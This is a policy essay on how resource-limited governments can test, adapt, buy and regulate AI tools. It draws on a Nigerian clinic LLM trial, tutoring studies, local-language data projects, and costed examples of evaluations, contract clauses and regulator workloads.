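A chatbot can do well on written cases and still be of little help in a clinic. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 test of a language model in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 660 patients and 21 community health workers. A health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after the model commented on it. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and the AI's advice did not affect the treatment. The doctor later rated both versions of the plan without being told which one the health worker had revised.

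The evidence here only partly supports the World Bank's example of a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests. The model already had instructions to avoid excessive testing. Its comments led health workers to plan fewer malaria tests but more tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

| Condition | Plans with a test before the AI's comments | Plans with a test after them | Doctors' own plans |
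|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54% | 50% | 24% |
| Urinary tract infection | 8% | 12% | 4% |
| Anaemia | 9% | 15% | 5% |

The comments added 42 tests for urinary infections and anaemia, two of which were positive. The doctors' low testing rates are an imperfect standard, because the doctors missed most cases of anaemia. A urine test costs about 50 cents, so testing might be worth paying for even if few results are positive.

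Assessments of the tool depended on who made them. Health workers said it had helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases. Academic doctors who read only the records of 59 selected patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. Doctors who had met those patients saw no statistically significant improvement. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training and gave more weight to treating high blood pressure. But a ministry that asked only the tool's users, or only people reading records, would have concluded that it clearly worked.

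The health workers also did little to filter out bad advice. Of all the model's suggestions, 53 percent would have brought a plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58 percent of the suggestions that workers followed. A vendor's assurance that a human always makes the final decision is therefore worth testing too.

The study took place in the dry season, when only about 3 percent of patients had malaria, so it provides little evidence of how the tool would perform in the rainy season. Newer models may give better advice, but *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, found that even strong models recommended unnecessary care, missed needed care and changed their advice when the patient's wording changed in medically irrelevant ways.

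### A small test before buying

The health ministry in the invented example can apply all of this to the symptom checker before signing anything. The World Bank recommends setting the passing standard before testing begins and not deploying a tool that fails on local data. Otherwise a ministry under pressure can decide that a disappointing score is good enough.

The pass mark needs to be set by comparison with an existing method. In Bangladesh, researchers surveyed 5,000 households, trained a model on some of them to identify poor households from mobile phone records, and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was about 20 percent higher than that of the usual method, which estimates poverty from survey answers about a household. An official who saw only the model's error rate would not have known that the usual method did better. For the symptom checker, the natural comparison is with the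 nurses who advise patients now.

The ministry also has to decide how many cases to test. Emergencies matter most but are rare. If 2 percent of users have one, a test on 1,000 ordinary consultations would include only about 20. Even if the chatbot caught all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent. If it caught all of 100 emergencies, that upper limit would fall to about 3 percent. The ministry should therefore collect emergency cases deliberately, for example from old hospital records, and test at least 100 in each language.

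Suppose the ministry tests the chatbot on 200 emergencies and it misses three. This could be bad luck or a defect, depending on how often nurses miss emergencies. If nurses miss 1 in 100, an equally good chatbot would miss three or more in about a third of such tests. If nurses miss 1 in 1,000, it would do so in about one test in 900, and the ministry should suspect a defect.

A test with so many emergencies makes false alarms look less common than they will be in real use. Suppose the northern-language test has 100 emergencies and 150 milder cases, and the chatbot sends 92 of the emergencies and 15 of the milder cases to hospital. Of the people it sends, 86 percent need to go. At the same rates, if 20 of 1,000 real users had emergencies, the chatbot would send about 18 of them and 98 of the other 980 to hospital. Only about 16 percent of the people sent would need to go, so a rural hospital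 has to plan for a much larger share of false alarms than in the test.

The whole test could fit into the month the minister has allowed. It would need one evaluator with statistical training, two doctors and six nurses, three for each language. The budget assumes day rates of $150 for the evaluator and each doctor, and $40 for each nurse.

| Stage | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | The evaluator and doctors define a missed emergency and write down the pass mark | $900 |
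| Write the cases | Nurses write 250 cases in each language, and the doctors agree on the right advice for each | $2,610 |
| Run the test | Nurses enter each case twice in different words, then answer cases that colleagues wrote so that the two sets of answers can be compared | $1,710 |
| Watch people use it | 60 patients try the chatbot on their own phones in two clinics, with a nurse present | $3,080 |
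| Analyse and report | The evaluator calculates results for each language and compares them with the pass mark | $600 |

The total is $8,900, about 2 percent of one year's price if the vendor charges $420,000. A ministry without an evaluator would have to find one, and hiring an international consultant would raise the cost. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their own audits as small engagements on modest budgets but publish no prices.

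Some questions will remain open after a month. Patients may not trust the chatbot enough to follow its advice. The World Bank gives the example of a chatbot that correctly identifies high-risk pregnancies but changes nothing, because the women have no transport to a clinic. Finding out whether a tool makes a difference requires comparing places with and without it over many months. If the ministry lacks the expertise, the Bank advises working with an outside research partner. It also wants donors to pay for such studies.

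The ministry should keep its 500 cases secret, because a vendor that had seen them could tune the chatbot to pass. It can then rerun them whenever the maker changes the model. The nurses' answers and the pass mark already exist, so a repeat would cost at most about $2,000.

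## Adapting tools to local languages, data and conditions

If the symptom checker passes the ministry's test in the capital but fails it in the north, the ministry can still keep the tool and adapt it. There are several ways to do this, some of which take only days. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that a November 2026 thematic brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI describes a wider set of options: countries can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. The panel says the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. It also found that data and data governance have the highest reuse value but currently receive the least investment.

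The panel's point about reuse matters for a ministry with little money because a collection of questions from northern patients will help with next year's chatbot as much as with this one, while many changes to a model are lost when the model is replaced.

### Instructions and examples

The cheapest method is to attach hidden instructions for the chatbot to each patient's message. The vendor might add a page that lists the tests rural clinics offer, explains some northern expressions for chest pain and shows ten well-handled conversations. This changes the chatbot's replies without changing the underlying model. For this, the ministry needs a nurse who knows the chatbot's typical mistakes, someone who can write precisely, and its tester.

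Writing good instructions can still take a long time. *five recent ai tutoring studies*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, describes a tutor built from OpenAI's GPT-4 and written instructions to give only small hints. The instructions took "several months" to write. With the tutor, students' quiz scores rose from 2.75 to 4.5 out of 5, twice the gain of the control group.

A model may also fail to follow its instructions. The one that Abaluck and colleagues tested in Nigeria was instructed to avoid excessive testing, yet its comments led health workers to plan more urine tests. Instructions also cannot teach a model a language, so if it does not understand northern sentences, a glossary of twenty expressions will help with little beyond those expressions.

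### Connecting the tool to local documents

Retrieval gives a model documents to consult before it answers. In a typical system, software splits the national treatment guidelines into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the patient's question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and sends them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and can cite them, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

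Buenos Aires uses retrieval in Boti, a WhatsApp chatbot that helps residents with more than 1,300 government procedures. The World Bank reports that the city developed the system with Amazon Web Services, and that it identifies what a person is trying to do instead of only matching keywords.

A software developer can connect a modest set of documents to a chatbot in a few weeks, but the ministry also needs an official to update those documents continually. If the clinic list is two years old, the chatbot will send patients to clinics that have closed. Many public records in developing countries are on paper or scattered across agencies, so scanning and sorting them may take longer than writing the software.

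A tool that answers patients' questions from clinical guidelines can fail to find the right passage or fail to use it correctly. Suppose the search software finds the right passage for 90 percent of questions and the model uses it correctly 95 percent of the time. About 86 percent of answers will then be right (0.90 × 0.95). If patients write in a local language and the guidelines are in English, the software might find the right passage only 70 percent of the time, and only about 67 percent of answers would be right. Translating the guidelines could then help more than buying a better model.

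### Training the model further

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, producing a new version. Engineers give the model example questions with good answers and adjust its weights slightly after each batch, so that its answers move closer to the examples. The ministry needs people who speak the language to write and check the examples, a machine-learning engineer, and either an open-weight model or a vendor that allows fine-tuning.

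Engineers can adapt a model without adjusting every weight. One block of weights in a mid-sized model might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. Low-rank adaptation leaves this grid unchanged and adds two thin grids of 4,096 by 8, which multiply together to form a correction. The engineers train only those 65,536 new numbers, 0.4 percent as many as in the original block, so they need much less computing power.

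Models adapted to local conditions can work well. The World Bank cites a small fine-tuned model that beat a far larger one at detecting hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. In Kenya, PROMPTS, a messaging service that has enrolled more than 3 million people, answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili. It uses UlizaLlama, an adapted version of Meta's Llama that runs on the service's own server. In a trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, women with access to PROMPTS learned more and sought care more often than women without it. The trial tested the service as a whole, so it did not measure how much the Swahili model contributed.

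Fine-tuning on the wrong examples can fail badly. People tend to write examples in a formal standard language, while patients use dialect. The World Bank describes a study of Arabic in which replacing a single key term in a formal sentence with its everyday Egyptian equivalent cut one leading model's accuracy from 94 to about 65 percent and another's from 90 to about 55 percent. Examples of how northern patients speak are more useful to the ministry than a larger number of formal ones.

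Fine-tuning is better at changing a model's behaviour than at giving it new knowledge. A model with very limited ability in a language needs continued pretraining, which means training it further on a large new body of text. Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, came from training Meta's Llama 3 further, mainly on regional data in Spanish and Portuguese. Nearly 200 professionals from more than 60 institutions in 15 countries took part, far more than one health ministry could assign.

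A cheaper alternative is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. The small model will probably also copy the large one's mistakes in the northern language. The World Bank notes concerns that distillation appropriates other companies' work.

### Small models for one task

Some jobs do not need a language model. The simplest kind of small AI can, for example, identify a plant disease from a photograph of a leaf. Specialists label examples, and a data scientist trains a model on them with modest computing power. The model can run on a phone without an internet connection, and it is easier to test than a chatbot because it has only a few possible answers.

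The World Bank reports that Nuru, a tool that diagnoses crop diseases from leaves, has been more accurate than the extension officers who advise farmers. Cough Against TB, which the Indian institute Wadhwani AI built with the government's tuberculosis division, screens people by the sound of their cough. It flagged 9 in 10 people who had the disease, which is enough to help decide who needs a confirmatory test. A ministry would also want to know how many healthy people it flagged.

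According to the UN Innovation Network's summary of the UN panel's brief, task-specific tools have already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Xinhua reports that the panel also thinks countries using narrow systems or adapted open models can avoid many AI risks. This is true of some risks, but narrow models have their own. A model trained to recognize only three leaf diseases may misdiagnose a fourth as one of those three. Conditions can also change, as with the eye-screening tool that rejected pictures because of the light in the clinics.

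### Getting data in local languages

Fine-tuning and speech recognition depend on local data, which most languages lack. The World Bank reports that most African languages have fewer than 10 hours of clearly licensed, usable audio.

Malawi shows how quickly the supply of local-language data can grow. Its National Language Data Trust, a partnership between a World Bank data programme and the Malawi Research and Education Network, signed 15 licensing agreements with media houses and government agencies. The available high-quality audio in Chichewa, which millions of Malawians speak, grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. Much of the material already existed in archives, but researchers had lacked permission to use it. The preliminary cost estimate is less than $10 an hour across audio, text and video combined. If that average holds for audio, 10,000 hours cost less than $100,000.

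The World Bank is describing its own project here, and hours of audio are only an input. Speech recognition systems need transcripts for much of their training and all of their testing, but broadcast recordings usually come without them. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) follows ten people transcribing Bambara, a language of Mali, for a month, and notes that professionals typically take 3 to 6 hours to transcribe an hour of English. If Chichewa took as long, transcribing 10,000 hours would take 30,000 to 60,000 hours of work. At an assumed $3 an hour, the transcripts would cost $90,000 to $180,000, possibly more than the recordings. Transcribing a well-chosen 500 hours at the same rates would cost $4,500 to $9,000.

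The trust's terms also limit the material to researchers with noncommercial purposes, so a company selling a chatbot to the health ministry would need the paid subscription that the trust has planned with a local law firm. The fees would compensate the content's owners and help cover the trust's running costs. In June 2026 the World Bank chose Malawi to pilot a project, with Gates Foundation funding, that will train AI models to understand and communicate in Chichewa, according to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026).

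Other projects record people specifically for AI. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reported that African Next Voices had collected 9,000 hours of conversation in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and made them freely available to developers. *The Thiomi Dataset* (Mutisya, Mugane and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 601,000 text annotations and 385,000 audio recordings for ten African languages, from over 100 contributors. Nine of the languages have recordings, so there could be little more than a dozen contributors for each. A speech system trained on so few voices may struggle with accents missing from its data, so a ministry should ask how many people spoke as well as how many recordings exist.

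Many such projects rely on volunteers. The World Bank warns that their funding is limited and unpredictable and that they often lack formal support from governments or universities. Charging users is one way to pay for upkeep. DataTrust Africa, the noncommercial organisation behind *Speech Corpus of Public Radio Recordings from Northern Uganda*, sets any access fees to recover its processing and infrastructure costs. Broadcasters keep ownership of the original audio. But fees may deter the small local developers who most need the data. A government can support such projects more cheaply by contributing its own recordings and documents, as agencies in Malawi did.

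Artificial data may fill some gaps, and researchers at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana are exploring its use in health care and agriculture. But models trained on other models' output can drift towards the most common patterns, a problem called model collapse, which first harms people whose speech is already rare in the data.

### Fitting the tool to phones and classrooms

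Adaptation can also mean changing how people reach a tool and when they use it. Rori, a mathematics tutor from a network of schools called Rising Academies, leads pupils through more than 500 short lessons on WhatsApp. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* describes it as usable on affordable phones without much data, unlike video lessons. Rori reaches fewer devices than a voice line does, because the phones have to run WhatsApp. The World Bank counts Rori as small AI because it suits the phones people have, although the model behind it is large and runs in the cloud. The Bank puts its running cost at about $5 per student.

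*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) compared two groups of pupils in grades 3 to 9 at Rising Academies' schools in Ghana. Both had ordinary mathematics lessons, and one also used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall. Pupils took a test twice over eight months. According to the World Bank, Rori raised scores by roughly the equivalent of a year of learning.

That is a large gain for $5, but it may overstate the AI's effect. Pupils with Rori spent an extra hour a week on mathematics, and an hour of paper exercises might have produced some of the same gain. The LessWrong summary reports that 25 percent of the initial 637 students dropped out of the study. The schools also had unusually close support. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the earlier evaluation involved frequent monitoring visits to make sure pupils used Rori as planned. The researchers therefore designed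 a pilot in government schools and other low-cost private schools. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a proposed, much larger trial to test whether the gains hold across different schools.

A general foreign product can also work without a national version. In Sierra Leone, researchers from Google and Fab AI randomly assigned access to Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 classrooms. The students came from 12 schools, and the education ministry supported the trial (Ghahramani, 2026, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*). The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, a total of 12 hours.

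Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60 percent of the comparison group. The figure covers all students whose classes had access, including the 31 percent who did not use the feature. Google was testing its own product and the trial lasted only eight weeks, but it was randomised and preregistered. The result cannot be ranked against Rori's because the pupils, tests and comparison lessons differed. Still, an education ministry that wants to commission its own tutor should first find out whether that tutor would do better than Google's.

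Access also matters for emergency reporting in Malawi. The Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a service that lets people report emergencies in Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao by calling a toll-free number on a basic phone. According to the project, response times fell from 72 hours to 6. A toll-free number with a human operator might also have shortened them considerably, so the drop is weak evidence of the language technology's value.

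### What adapted tools cost to keep

Adapting a tool creates a maintenance job, and how big it is depends on the method.

| Method | When the underlying model changes | When local conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | Revise the wording, because a new model may respond to it differently | Edit a page of text |
| Retrieval | Keep the documents and adjust the software if necessary | Replace the outdated documents |
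| Fine-tuning | Repeat the training on the new model | Collect new examples and train again |
| Small single-task model | Nothing, if the ministry holds its own copy | Label new examples and train again |

The ministry also has to rerun its test after every change. Suppose nurses write 3,000 example conversations for fine-tuning. Each nurse writes ten a day and is paid $40 a day, so the examples cost $12,000. An engineer works for 30 days at $150 a day, and rented machines cost $500, which brings the first version to $17,000. When a better model appears, the ministry can reuse the examples, so the move costs $4,750, made up of 15 days of engineering, the machines and a $2,000 repeat test. If the ministry moves to a new model twice a year, two years of upkeep cost $19,000, more than the original work. Writing the examples again would add $12,000 to each move, which illustrates the UN panel's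 point about reuse.

A ministry can also keep using its old adapted model. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but an adapted model that nobody updates falls further behind every month. The World Bank worries most about outdated models in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers keep improving. An old model that reads crop photographs well may remain useful for years.

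Teams that adapt an existing model may not always have a suitable newer one to move to. Latam-GPT and UlizaLlama both build on Meta's Llama, and Meta has since launched a newer model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. The existing Llama models remain available, but teams that want to stay current may have to start again with another company's model.

Model size also limits the choice. Models with more than 100 billion parameters need over 200 gigabytes of memory and usually a data centre, while one with fewer than 10 billion can run on a laptop. A ministry that wants to keep patients' conversations on a single server therefore cannot run the largest open models, and smaller ones may perform worse in African languages, as Gemma 3 did in the tests by Azime and colleagues. An adapted local tool can easily be worse than the foreign product it replaces, so the ministry should give both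 the same test.

### Adapting, building or doing neither

Adapting makes most sense when a good tool exists and the ministry can identify what is wrong with it. The ministry should try the cheapest method that could fix the problem. Instructions can stop the chatbot from recommending unavailable tests, and retrieval can supply the clinic list. Only the language problem justifies further training, and another developer may already have done that training. Developers in Southeast Asia released 35 language models for the region between 2020 and 2024, and some of them handle more than ten languages.

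Whether the ministry should run the adapted model on its own server is a separate decision. If a rented server and half an engineer's time cost $45,000 a year, and a commercial service charges 4 cents per consultation, the server is cheaper only above 1,125,000 consultations a year ($45,000 ÷ $0.04). At 200,000 consultations a year, the commercial service would cost $8,000. The ministry might still choose its own server to protect patients' privacy, at an extra $37,000 a year. If the commercial price halved, the break-even point would double.

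Building a general language model from scratch is far more expensive. India gave Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 chips for six months. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that is about $35 million, excluding engineers' pay. The World Bank treats building from scratch as an option when other methods cannot overcome the mismatch. Building a small model for one task is much more realistic, especially for tasks that no company has a reason to take on, such as sending citizens' requests to the right government office.

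Some jobs are not worth automating. The World Bank points out that shops in developing countries rarely install camera-based checkout systems, because cashiers cost less than the equipment. Likewise, if an office clerk who earns $5 an hour spends an hour each working day sorting letters, a tool that sorted them would save about $1,300 a year, less than many small tools cost to maintain.

Waiting can also be the best choice. In 2022 the smallest model that matched the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, and by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion matched it. A newer model may handle a language acceptably without adaptation even if today's models handle it badly, particularly if the language has plenty of public text. This is less likely for a language with very few speakers, and adapting a tool for so few people is expensive per person. The $17,000 of fine-tuning comes to less than a cent each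 for 2 million people, but $3.40 each for 5,000. For the smaller group, the ministry could instead spend the money on a nurse who answers the phone in their language.

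## Buying and regulating AI tools with few staff

A ministry that has tested a tool and knows what to change still has to buy it, and the terms of the purchase can matter more than the national AI policy. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on workshops and meetings with eleven countries and territories, found that officials make many of the most consequential decisions about AI through procurement, vendor contracts and software updates, or informally, while using AI without clear guidance. UNDP gathered this evidence through its own advisory programme and did not count decisions, so the finding is better evidence that such decisions happen than of how common they are.

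Officials can easily miss some of these decisions because they often do not recognise the AI inside software they already use (UNDP, *Where the AI arc bends*, 2026). Suppose the yearly update of the health ministry's records system adds a feature that suggests which patients to call back. Nobody tests the feature, because the ministry did not set out to buy an AI tool. In every software contract, the ministry could require the vendor to state whether the product ranks, predicts or advises, and to notify it before an update adds such a feature.

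Staff also bring in AI tools themselves. The World Bank cites a study of more than 32,000 employees in 47 countries, almost half of whom had uploaded sensitive data from their organisation to public AI platforms. Most of them were probably not civil servants, but government clerks with a backlog have the same reasons to do it.

In Trinidad and Tobago, the most detailed national case, people UNDP consulted saw procurement as a way to govern AI without waiting for a law, through conditions in vendor contracts and practical guidance for public servants. Several institutions share oversight, which makes coordination difficult. The government is still developing its national AI framework, with UNDP as its partner, so the case shows what is planned but not yet whether vendors comply. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that institutions in Rwanda needed clearer arrangements for coordinating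 on AI risks and referring problems to someone who could act.

### From need to exit

The health ministry's first decision is whether AI suits its problem. Suppose the minister wants the symptom checker because hospital queues are long. If the cause is that rural clinics close at noon, the chatbot will send patients to closed clinics. Spotting this requires knowing how patients and nurses behave, which a district nurse may understand when a software engineer does not. The usual mistake is to start from a tool that someone has offered. In a field experiment cited by the World Bank, firms prompted to look for uses of AI across more of their work found more uses and performed better. Ministries may not gain as much, but the search requires few resources.

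Next the ministry decides how ambitious to be. The World Bank advises agencies with partly paper records and weak oversight to begin with proven tools, adapt them only in targeted pilots, and not build models. Agencies with working administrative systems can begin with adaptation. *Harnessing AI* (2026), a report from the British policy forum Wilton Park, similarly sorts countries into "Explorers", "Infra Ready", "Governance Ready" and "Leaders", each with its own order of investment. The decision requires a frank account of the agency's data, staff and budget, most of which a records manager and a finance officer can supply.

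The common mistake is to buy a system the agency cannot run. A national language model attracts more publicity than well-kept clinic records. The Bank links such mismatches between systems and capacity to studies in which one in six IT projects went over budget by about 200 percent.

The trial then has to end in a decision to buy, change or reject the tool, which requires an official willing to decide as well as a tester. Participants in Wilton Park's *Harnessing and adopting AI* complained of "pilot-itis", meaning pilots that nobody has planned to fund, buy or run afterwards. They also observed that public servants often find it safer to say no than yes. An official who is afraid both to approve a tool and to offend its donor may let the pilot continue. When it sets the pass mark, the ministry can prevent this by naming the official who will decide and a date on which permission to use the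 tool lapses.

For the contract, the ministry needs a lawyer who works with someone who can explain how the model, the data and the interface connect. The ministry can later replace one of these parts if the vendor supplies them separately, but it may have to replace everything if it accepts them as a single package. A long technical specification can also cause trouble because it fixes the design before anyone has seen it work.

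The World Bank describes an alternative in Rwanda called Public Procurement for Innovation. An agency states a public problem, and firms compete in stages to solve it while keeping the rights to what they build. This can help local companies get into government contracting, but officials have to judge competing solutions at every stage, which takes more skill than comparing prices.

Once the service is running, someone decides each month whether to leave it alone, demand a correction or suspend it. The Bank suggests tracking simple quantities, such as the share of cases a tool flags, and investigating sudden changes. If the chatbot referred 12 percent of users to hospital in March and 19 percent in April, an outbreak may have begun or the model may have changed. An official can start to find out by calling a hospital and the vendor, but no one will make those calls if the ministry disbanded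 the project team at launch.

Finally, the ministry decides whether to renew, invite other bids or close the service. It needs an engineer who can load the old records into another system. Ministries tend to discover in the last month of the contract that they have no such engineer, or that the exported file is unusable. Loading an export into a spare database every year would reveal both problems while the vendor still has a reason to help.

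### Authority and standing budgets

Four or five people, most of them part-time, could do these jobs, but they would not necessarily have any power over the purchase. The World Bank states that governments that give digital teams authority over AI procurement tend to have much better outcomes.

The evidence that giving technical staff a say in these decisions improves results is thin. The Bank argues that governments waste digital talent if they exclude it from them, citing *Accelerate*, a 2018 book on how organisations deliver software, and a 2024 work by Jennifer Pahlka, an American writer on government technology. Its example, Brazil's gov.br portal, is a success, but the Bank doesn't compare it with other cases. Governments with strong digital teams are also more likely to give them authority, so better results might come from the teams' skill rather than their authority. A convincing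 study would follow similar agencies before and after some of them gave their technical staff a say.

The recommendation is still reasonable for a ministry with one tester, because it costs almost nothing. The ministry gains little from testing a tool if the procurement office can sign the contract despite the tester's objection. Requiring the tester's written opinion before any contract goes ahead would preserve most of the benefit, even if the minister can overrule it.

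The World Bank also argues that governments pay more when they fund AI as a project that finishes at launch. Vendors usually charge by use, models change and performance declines, so most of the cost comes later. Without a budget for upkeep, the system deteriorates until the government buys a new one at a higher price. The Bank instead proposes a small permanent team with a stable budget and smaller contracts. It reports that practitioners think most government technology could deliver 85 percent of the required functions at 10 percent of the usual cost if governments started small.

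That estimate comes from Pahlka's experience, and the Bank's chart of rising costs is an illustration adapted from Pahlka, not a set of measured budgets. UNDP came to a similar conclusion about digital projects in general. Digital Watch's *UNDP highlights challenges in public sector digital transformation outcomes* lists funding software as a one-time investment among six recurring problems. Neither the Bank nor UNDP compares the two funding methods.

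Whether upkeep saves money depends on how much it extends a system's life. Suppose a system costs $400,000 and lasts four years without upkeep or eight years with it. The purchase then costs $100,000 a year without upkeep and $50,000 a year with it, so upkeep saves money only if it costs less than $50,000 a year. Upkeep may be worth more than that for a symptom checker, because a neglected one can give dangerous advice long before anyone replaces it.

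### What a clause is worth without an enforcer

A contract's usefulness depends on how well the ministry can notice a breach and act on it, but a comparison of seven common clauses shows that some keep part of their value even if the ministry does nothing.

| Clause | What someone has to do | What remains if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Data ownership and export | Load a full export into another system every year | A legal claim to records that may be unreadable |
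| Audit access | Send a person to examine the tool | A right that a later auditor can still use |
| Notice of model changes | Rerun the test before the new version goes live | A dated list that helps to trace a fault afterwards |
| Performance threshold | Measure performance and demand the remedy | Almost nothing |
| Publication of evaluations | Check that the vendor has published all of them | A good deal, because doctors, journalists and other ministries can read them |
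| Short term | Prepare another bid before the contract expires | A renewal on the vendor's terms |
| Exit help | Plan the move and supervise the vendor's staff | A promise from a company that is losing the customer |

These judgements about incentives are not based on a study of actual contracts. They suggest that a ministry with very few staff should insist first on publication and audit access, because these let outsiders do some of the work.

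The ownership clause has to cover more than patients' records. The World Bank wants contracts to state that the government also owns the interaction logs, manuals and configuration choices that build up during use, in portable formats. Samoa Observer's *UNDP warns that AI could widen inequalities* reports that participants in a government workshop with UNDP asked how Samoa could keep ownership of its digital technologies and AI. For a health ministry, that depends largely on having files that another company's software can open.

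A performance threshold needs careful wording because the ministry may be unable to check it from real conversations. Suppose the contract requires the chatbot to catch 95 percent of emergencies. If there are 200,000 consultations a year and 2 percent are emergencies, a chatbot that just meets the threshold misses about 17 emergencies each month among the roughly 14,700 people it does not send to hospital. A nurse who reread 300 of those conversations every month would find a missed emergency about once every three months, too few to prove a breach.

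A government can tie the contract's threshold to its own secret test cases and state how many misses count as a failure. If the test has 100 emergencies and the contract allows five misses, a chatbot that catches 95 percent of emergencies on average will fail more than a third of the time by chance, and the vendor will rightly object. If failure means ten or more misses, that chatbot will fail about 3 times in 100, while one that misses 15 percent of emergencies will fail about 19 times in 20.

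A one-year contract gives the ministry a chance to leave each year, but it also lets the vendor raise the price each year, which can hurt a ministry that can't leave. The ministry is better off with a short contract that only it can extend, at a capped price. The World Bank similarly recommends safeguards against price rises, a path for moving to another system, and the right to invite new bids.

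Exit help is easier to value. If a contract obliges the vendor to do $200,000 of the work of switching to another tool, the most the vendor can charge falls by $40,000 a year over five years. But a bankrupt vendor cannot provide that help, as the collapse of Babyl's parent company showed in Rwanda. In *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels*, Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state responsible for technology in the Maldives, proposes escrow, in which a third party holds the model and releases it under defined conditions. Escrow protects a ministry only if the ministry can find someone to run the released model.

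A ministry can also require the vendor to act first. The contract might make each invoice payable only once the vendor has delivered that quarter's data export and a list of model changes. A finance officer can withhold payment until both arrive without knowing anything about AI. For free tools, the ministry can grant permission to operate for six months at a time and require the same documents before each renewal.

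### A new law, existing regulators or voluntary standards

A ministry's contract with an AI vendor binds only those two parties. It does not protect a patient whose private insurer uses a risk score, and a patient harmed by the ministry's own chatbot may have no right to enforce the contract. Regulation can cover both patients, but it also requires staff.

In an office of ten people, three might handle management, finance and administration. The other seven, working 220 days a year each, would provide 1,540 working days. The table gives invented but plausible figures, in working days, for a year under each approach.

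| Work | New AI law | Existing sector regulators | Voluntary standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and guidance | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Reviews of tools, at 15 days each | 900 (60 tools) | 300 (20 tools) | 150 (10 tools) |
| Complaints | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Investigations and appeals | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Coordination with other bodies | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Total | 1,750 | 750 | 350 |

The new law would take 210 more days of work than the office has. Most of the work is reviewing 60 tools, so a law that required reviews of only the 20 most dangerous would take 1,150 days, which the office can manage. The number of tools a law covers can matter as much as the choice of instrument, because an office that must review every tool will probably do all the reviews badly.

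Many offices are much smaller. According to Shareef, data protection authorities in small island states have one to five technical staff. An authority with three people has 660 working days a year, which is not enough to finish the 60 reviews even if it did nothing else. Supporting the sector regulators would also take slightly more time than it has.

The sector approach appears to need few staff partly because existing regulators do much of the work. The health regulator handles complaints about the chatbot, the central bank handles credit scores, and the office of ten supplies technical advice. If the health regulator has no staff to spare, the complaints will wait there instead. The approach has the advantage that these regulators already have legal powers, inspectors and some knowledge of their field, and hospitals are used to answering to the health regulator.

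Participants at Wilton Park favoured this arrangement, with a central body to fill gaps and keep the regulators consistent. Rwanda's and Trinidad and Tobago's difficulties with coordination show why that body is necessary. When a chatbot gives bad advice because a telecoms company's voice software misheard the caller, two regulators can each reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it. The central body could do a lot of good just by running one telephone number for reporting incidents and deciding which regulator handles each one.

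Voluntary standards cost the least, but nobody has to follow them. The World Bank considers them a powerful starting point but warns that market forces alone may not be enough. A standard becomes more useful when a ministry copies it into a contract, because the vendor then has to meet it. Shareef wants the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, to adopt standards that a government can meet in stages as its capacity grows. One would require vendors to provide a machine-readable list of their training-data sources, subcontractors and the countries involved. An official with little time could then compare two products.

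Broad AI laws are still new, and the World Bank describes the evidence on their effectiveness as only emerging. Passing a law can also use up effort needed to enforce it. A study discussed at Wilton Park found that governments were implementing only 55 percent of nearly 500 AI frameworks. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, also need staff, so an office of ten would have to limit how many companies it admitted. UNDP helped Ecuador draw up a roadmap for a sandbox.

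Some protections require legislation. A procurement contract cannot give citizens the right to appeal against a private bank's automated decisions, and a new minister can drop clauses that a predecessor insisted on. Participants at Wilton Park wanted binding rules for high-risk AI, especially in public administration, because government use of AI is an exercise of state power.

For an office of ten, it seems sensible to start by putting strong terms into the government's own contracts, as people in Trinidad and Tobago proposed, and working through existing regulators. A short law could then fill the gaps those regulators find, such as a right of appeal and a power to demand information from vendors. The office would probably need a longer law only if many harmful tools fell under no regulator.

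### When the market is too small to set terms

Shareef objects to all this advice on the grounds that small states cannot impose terms on anyone. A small state buying a digital identity system may have two credible vendors, and its contract is too small to matter much to a global supplier. UNDP's *building digital foundations in small island digital states* (2026) also lists narrow vendor markets among these states' main constraints. A minister choosing between a cyclone model whose workings a foreign company keeps secret and no warning system will take the model, whatever terms the contract lacks.

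Joint purchasing could make it profitable for a vendor to add functions that it would refuse to add for one small state. Suppose, as an invented example, that adding data export and audit functions would cost the vendor $150,000. One state pays $60,000 a year for three years, and 30 percent of that is profit, so the vendor earns $54,000 and will refuse. If three such states ask for the functions, it earns $162,000, just enough to cover the cost. If twelve ask, it earns $648,000, and a rival may offer the functions first.

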